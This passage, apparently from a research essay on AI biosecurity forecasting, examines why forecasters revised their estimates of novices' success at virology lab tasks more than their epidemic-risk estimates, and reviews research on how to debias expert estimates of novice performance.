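The forecasters evidently accepted the trial's results. In a 2026 repeat of the survey, they cut their predictions for novices with AI to 7 percent and became much more pessimistic about novices completing a longer virology project. Parry and colleagues note that the risk estimates fell by notably less. Most of the change in the forecasters' views about novices therefore did not carry over into their estimates of how likely an epidemic is.

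Respondents might have reasoned that a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about 2028. Rodriguez and colleagues have since supported that view by finding that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back. But that reasoning doesn't match the forecasters' own predictions, since their median for a repeat of the trial as late as 2030 was only 11 percent.

A more convincing explanation is that novices account for only a small part of the risk. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents, such as leaks from professional laboratories, that don't involve novices. Righetti suggests that leaving out accidents may partly explain why the model's baseline of 0.15 percent is half the 2025 survey's. If accidents are half of the risk, and novices are a quarter of the other half, then novices account for an eighth of the total. Cutting their success rate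 from 27 to 7 percent would reduce the total risk by about 9 percent, from 0.3 to 0.27 percent, which most people would still round to 0.3.

So the 30 people who changed nothing may have been reasonable. But those shares are rough and rest on one researcher's model of people acting alone. The forecasters' own hypothetical estimates imply that novices matter more than the shares suggest. On the straight line above, a fall from 27 to 7 percent should have cut the risk by about half.

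The gap between laboratory skill and risk extends beyond this survey. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity evaluations are from estimating real-world risk.

Respondents may also not have based their risk estimates mainly on novice skill. In the first survey, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median risk of 0.18 percent, not far below the whole group's 0.3 percent. The middle half of all answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The virologists' median forecast for novices without AI was about four times the superforecasters', so disagreement of that size about novices can explain only a small part of the disagreement about risk. Jia and colleagues worry that biosecurity professionals rely too heavily on laboratory inexperience as a protection. If these respondents had relied on it heavily, they should have been more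 reassured to learn that novices did worse than expected.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already given, would produce the same pattern. Someone who wrote 0.3 percent three months earlier can easily repeat that answer and has no natural scale for judging whether 0.2 percent would be better. Very small probabilities are hard to tell apart, even for people who think carefully about them.

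Respondents also saw one another's forecasts between the two surveys, and their estimates ended up closer together. Moving toward the middle of the group should lower about as many estimates as it raises, so it doesn't easily explain why 26 fell and only nine rose. But respondents with very low estimates may have felt less need to change them.

Six of the 15 best forecasters and 20 of the other 50 people lowered their risk estimates, 40 percent of each group. This makes the trial's influence harder to judge, because if surprise at the result had driven the changes, the best forecasters, who had less to learn from it, should have changed their estimates less often. But even they had expected more from AI, and with only 15 of them, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

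These data can show that forecasters changed their minds about novices much more than about risk. They can't distinguish anchoring from a considered belief that novices matter little, because either would lead many people to leave their risk estimates unchanged. Individual answers would reveal the difference. A respondent whose hypothetical risk estimates barely rise with novice success has no reason to revise her forecast of the risk after novices do poorly in a trial. But suppose she says the risk would quadruple if half of novices succeeded, then cuts her forecast of their success from 50 percent to 7 percent without changing her risk estimate. She is probably anchoring on her earlier estimate.

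## What makes experts' estimates more accurate

Forecasters quickly changed their minds about novices once they saw a trial's result. Trials are too slow and expensive to run for every question, so it would help if experts could correct their estimates without one. Psychologists have tried several ways to make this happen, and most have failed.

### Warnings, accountability and perspective-taking

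Telling people about the bias is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't seem to help. Tullis and Feder cite Pohl and Hell's *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing* (1996) as evidence that explicit warnings don't weaken the curse of knowledge. A warning gives the direction of the error but not its size. A virologist who knows that she overrates beginners still has to guess whether to subtract five points or 25 from her estimate.

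*Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (Kennedy, 1993) tested whether people judge better when they must justify their answers to someone else. Kennedy expected accountability to fix errors caused by too little effort, but not errors caused by what a person knows, because extra effort doesn't remove knowledge. The experiments supported both predictions. Accountability stopped MBA students from giving too much weight to the information they read last, but it didn't reduce the curse of knowledge in either students or professional auditors.

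In later experiments, Kennedy did remove the bias by having people explain why an outcome might not have happened. A survey could similarly ask a virologist to explain why a novice might fail before she gives an estimate. But Kennedy's participants only had to argue against a known outcome, whereas the virologist has to set aside a skill. Hinds gave experts a similar prompt, a list of beginners' common problems, and it didn't help.

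Paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably help either. Camerer's students earned more for accurate guesses and still leaned towards the figures they knew. Payment worked better in a 2004 study by Nicholas Epley and colleagues, in which people tasted two similar colas and estimated how many of their peers could tell them apart. Those who could earn money for an accurate guess gave lower estimates. But people who want to be accurate may seek the wrong information. *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) describes experiments in which participants valued extra information for predicting how uninformed people would do, even when having it lowered their earnings. An expert who prepares for a survey by reading up on the procedure may be making the same mistake.

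Another obvious remedy is to ask experts to take the novice's point of view. Damen, van der Wijst and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Can the curse of knowing be lifted?* with 226 employees of a Dutch banking group, who read short stories. In one, Tom tries a restaurant that his colleague June recommended and emails her that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". Readers knew whether his dinner was good, but June didn't, so she had no reason to suspect sarcasm. Half of the readers first practised answering questions from June's point of view, such as which staff outing she would choose.

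Readers then rated how June would take the message, from 1 (very sincere) to 7 (very sarcastic). Without the practice, their average rating was 3.06 when they knew Tom's experience had been bad and 2.17 when they knew it had been good. With the practice, the averages were 3.08 and 2.05, so the bias was no smaller.

The practice questions didn't help, perhaps because they were about June's tastes rather than what she knew about the dinner. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore asked some students what the recipient knew and corrected any wrong answers, but the students still expected her to hear sarcasm. Similarly, a virologist already knows that novices have no training, and reminding her of this doesn't tell her how well they will do.

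### Showing people what others actually thought

The same research group had more success with feedback in *Lifting the curse of knowing*. Damen, van Amelsvoort and colleagues (2021) gave 142 students 12 stories of this kind and had them guess twice how the recipient would take each message. Between guesses, one group learned how accurate their first guess had been, on a scale from "completely right" to "completely wrong". Another group read what the recipient did next, such as looking for her dancing shoes because she believed Tom had enjoyed his dance class. A third group read something irrelevant. The figures below are for stories in which Tom was being sarcastic. The right answer was always 1, because the recipient never had a reason to suspect sarcasm.

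| Feedback | Average first guess | Average second guess |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.34 | 3.84 |
| Accuracy of the guess | 2.68 | 1.80 |
| What the recipient did next | 3.91 | 1.58 |

On the second guess, only the students who had read about the recipient's reaction showed no bias, giving the same average rating whether or not Tom had enjoyed himself. But this mainly shows that they believed what they had read.

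The first guesses are a better test of learning, since students made most of them after feedback on earlier stories. Accuracy scores improved these guesses more than reading about reactions did. Students who read about reactions did only slightly better than those without feedback, and the difference could be due to chance. The students with accuracy scores may simply have learned that the answer was always 1. Damen and colleagues report that people who received feedback projected less in later judgments, but also cite evidence that such training often carries over poorly to other tasks and fades with time.

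### How examiners estimate what a borderline candidate knows

Examiners have faced a version of the virologist's problem for decades. To set a pass mark, they need to estimate how a barely competent candidate would do on a test, and many use a method that William Angoff described in 1971. Novaković (2008) describes the method in *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings*. Each judge pictures candidates who would pass on a good day and fail on a bad one, then estimates what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. Her percentages add up to the score she expects such a candidate to get, and the average of the judges' totals becomes the recommended pass mark.

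In this invented example, three judges set the pass mark for a sailing theory test with five questions.

| Question | Judge 1 (%) | Judge 2 (%) | Judge 3 (%) | Average (%) | Borderline candidates who answer correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right of way | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 | 80 |
| Charts | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Knots | 70 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 65 |
| Tides | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 30 |
| Weather | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
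| Total (marks out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.75 |

The judges recommend a pass mark of 3.3, so a candidate needs four correct answers. If they had known how borderline candidates actually perform, they would have set it at 2.75, and three correct answers would have been enough. Most of the error comes from overestimating candidates on charts and tides. The judges slightly underestimated them on weather, which offsets a little of the error in the total.

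Adding up the percentages of people who answer each question correctly gives the right average score, even if people who know about tides also tend to know about charts. A virologist needs more than her estimates for each task to work out what share of novices will complete all of them, because that share also depends on whether the same people succeed at each one.

In *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty* (Impara and Plake, 1998), 26 teachers estimated how their own sixth-grade students would do on a 50-question science test. The teachers were not very accurate about their students as a whole, and they did worse on the borderline students, on whom the Angoff method depends. Impara and Plake therefore questioned whether pass marks set this way are valid. Unlike these teachers, a virologist judging a task's difficulty for novices has to imagine a group she has never met.

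Judges' own knowledge also affects their estimates. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) had judges answer 45 questions before estimating how candidates would do, and the judges gave lower estimates for the questions they had got wrong. This looks like the curse of knowledge, but it may also be sensible, because a question that an expert gets wrong is probably hard for candidates too.

Studies of how well teachers judge individual students, including a 2012 meta-analysis by Südkamp, Kaiser and Möller, often report a correlation between the teachers' judgments and the students' test results. Mowrey and Farran (2016) point out that a correlation can show whether a teacher ranks students correctly, but not whether her estimates are too high or too low. They also cite several studies in which teachers judged high achievers more accurately than low achievers. This suggests that experts' estimates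 for novices may also be less accurate, although a teacher who expects everyone to do well would produce the same pattern without understanding her best students any better.

### When judges see real results

Many examining boards now show judges how candidates did before asking for final estimates. Novaković compared this practice with discussion alone. Seven experts in fitness training estimated results for two tests, discussed each question and then revised their estimates. For the second test, they also saw what percentage of all candidates had answered each question correctly.

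| | Test 1 (discussion only) | Test 2 (discussion and results) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates changed per judge | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Correlation with borderline candidates' results, before | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Correlation afterwards | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Recommended pass mark, before | 21 of 27 | 20 of 28 |
| Recommended pass mark, afterwards | 21 | 19 |
| Borderline candidates' average mark | 17.9 | 17.6 |

Discussion alone didn't help the judges. Once they saw the results, they got better at telling hard questions from easy ones but still expected too much of borderline candidates. Their average estimate fell by only 1.5 percentage points, less than half a mark, which rounding turned into a whole mark. The chairperson had told them that their estimates didn't need to match the results, but that the results were a good guide to which questions were harder, and the judges seem to have used them that way.

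The improvement in ranking is less impressive for two reasons. Even before they saw any results, the judges ranked the questions on Test 2 much better than those on the other test, so Test 2 may have been easier to judge. The 117 people whose results the judges saw also included the 46 borderline candidates, so a judge could have improved her ranking just by moving her estimates towards those results.

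Critics worry that judges who are shown examinees' results will copy them. Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009) tested this with a medical licensing exam in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*. They gave judges real results for some questions and altered results for others, and the judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases.

The judges had no particular reason to suspect the figures, so their trust was understandable. But it shows that experts can't be relied on to notice when data are wrong or come from the wrong group. If judges only repeat the data, examiners could use the data directly. Experts are more useful for predicting results that nobody has measured, but neither experiment tested whether seeing some results improves estimates for other questions.

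### Showing experts where novices fail

A similar proposal for biology is to show experts how novices did on each step before asking them to estimate its difficulty. Hong and colleagues' trial recorded 22 steps, so some of the data exist. The examination research suggests this would help experts rank the steps by difficulty. It would also replace some of the clues that Tullis and Feder say people lose as they learn.

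The main weakness of showing experts novices' results is that they may just copy them, but organisers could test for this by holding some results back. Suppose a virologist sees novices' results for cell culture and then estimates the difficulty of each step of cloning. If her cloning estimates are more accurate than those of colleagues who saw no results, she has learned something about novices in general. If they aren't, the data are useful only for the steps they describe. Nobody appears to have tried this test with laboratory work.

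The organisers would also have to say whether each percentage refers to all participants or only to those who reached that step. For virus production, an expert who confused these groups would be wrong by almost a factor of two.

### Asking about each stage

Experts could also estimate each stage separately, so that organisers can check whether the answers are consistent. Suppose a potter thinks that 80 percent of beginners could shape a bowl, 70 percent could glaze one and 60 percent could fire one. At most 60 percent could do all three. If no beginner failed at more than one stage, 20 + 30 + 40 = 90 percent would fail at some stage, so at least 10 percent could do all three. If the potter's overall estimate is 65 percent, she has contradicted herself and should reconsider her estimates.

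It is easier to combine the estimates if each question is about the people who got through the previous stage:

share who finish everything = share who finish stage 1 × share of those who finish stage 2 × share of those who finish stage 3

This formula holds whether or not the same people tend to succeed at each stage. In the trial's internet group, 42 of 76 people succeeded at cell culture, nine of those 42 at virus production and five of those nine at cloning. Multiplying the three fractions gives 5/76, or 6.6 percent, which is the share who completed all three tasks.

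Experts' estimates can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, as the trial organisers' were, and errors in the estimates for single stages still compound when the estimates are combined. Experts may also forget some stages, as the surgeons did, so someone who has watched novices do the task should help list the stages.

### Who should be on the panel

Panels could include people who learned the techniques recently, as the studies of phone users and algebra teachers suggest. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe teaching as its own form of expertise and warn that greater skill at a task can make it harder to see the task as a novice does.

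The right kind of experience may still help. Reeve, Holmes and colleagues (2001) found in *Debiasing the curse of knowledge and audit judgement* that relevant experience reduced the curse of knowledge among auditors in Sydney, whereas Kennedy's auditors showed the bias despite being professionals. By analogy, a scientist who has spent years training beginners might be a better judge of difficulty for novices than one who has spent those years on research.

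Former trial participants are the most obvious recent learners to ask, because they worked under the same rules as the people whose results they would predict. But each knows only one attempt well, and the trial's surveys of participants suggested that they may also be poor judges of how much AI helps.

Generalist forecasters are worth including because the superforecasters came closest to the trial's result, though they may just tend to give low numbers. Averaging their answers with the experts' would not have helped. For novices without AI, the midpoint between the superforecasters' and the virologists' medians is 19 percent, almost three times the actual rate. Averaging works best when some people guess too high and others too low.

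Virologists could instead rank the tasks by difficulty, while generalists estimate the average success rate. This would make sense if experts are better at ranking tasks than at estimating success rates, as some of the trivia results suggest. But the trial's organisers consulted experts and still misjudged which task was easiest, so anyone who uses experts' rankings should test them first.

### Pilots and scored predictions

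Even a small pilot can expose a large error in an estimate. Suppose ten novices try cloning and two succeed. If the true success rate were 58.5 percent, as the trial's organisers assumed, two or fewer would succeed less than 2 percent of the time. But the 95 percent interval for the true rate would be about 6 to 51 percent, so a pilot this small can't replace a trial.

A pilot also has to follow the same rules as the trial. If pilot participants have more time or get hints from staff, their results will make the task look easier than it is. The organisers ran pilots and still overestimated novices' success on two of the three tasks.

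Organisers could also record experts' predictions before every trial and score them afterwards. A common score is the average squared error, which has two parts:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance of the errors

The variance measures how much the errors differ from one another. For the two bakers at the start, the scores are:

| | Average error, squared | Variance of the errors | Average squared error |
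|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 900 | 87.5 | 987.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 687.5 | 687.5 |

Ben has the better score, but Anna's falls to 87.5 once organisers correct her average error, while his stays the same. Organisers should publish both parts of the score, because they would pick the wrong baker if they looked only at the total.

Separating the two parts requires predictions for many tasks or steps. Even at METR's proposed rate of two trials a year, an expert who made only one overall prediction per trial would have just ten scores after five years, each affected by luck. Predictions for each step would provide more data, although results from the same participants aren't fully independent.

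Experts may also learn from seeing other people's errors. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) ran an experiment with 277 people on three biases, including social projection, the tendency to assume that others think as we do. Some participants played a video game that tested them for these biases and corrected them. Others only watched a player's screen live. Watching reduced bias more than practice without training did.

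The people watching also learned from the game's explanations of the biases, not only from the player's mistakes. They saw someone else make judgments and receive corrections, which is closer to a virologist seeing her colleagues' forecasts scored than to her watching novices do lab work. Yoon and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards, but a virologist might not make another forecast for months.

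### Whether the lessons carry over

According to Larrick and Feiler, people develop expertise only where they get prompt, accurate feedback on a predictable task, and skill in one field rarely carries over to another. A virologist gets such feedback on some of her own experiments, but hardly ever on her guesses about how untrained people will perform. Even if she learned to predict how well one group of novices would do at one task, her predictions for a different task might not improve.

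Using the error in one estimate to correct others can make some more accurate and others less so. In their planning figures, the organisers expected 58.5 percent of people without AI to succeed at cloning, but 18 percent did. To correct for this, they could divide the odds of success in their other estimates by about six. For virus production, this would lower their estimate from 42 to 11 percent, close to the actual 12 percent. For cell culture, it would lower their estimate from 53 to 16 percent, although 55 percent succeeded.

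Feedback from one group of novices may also mislead experts about another. An expert who had learned to predict the results of the trial's participants, mostly undergraduates, would probably expect too much of a less able group and too little of people who had more time or could ask someone for help.

Lessons about AI go out of date fastest, because newer models may avoid the mistakes that held earlier users back. Organisers should therefore score predictions about novices without AI separately from predictions about how much AI adds, and apply corrections for AI's effect only to predictions about models similar to those in the trial.
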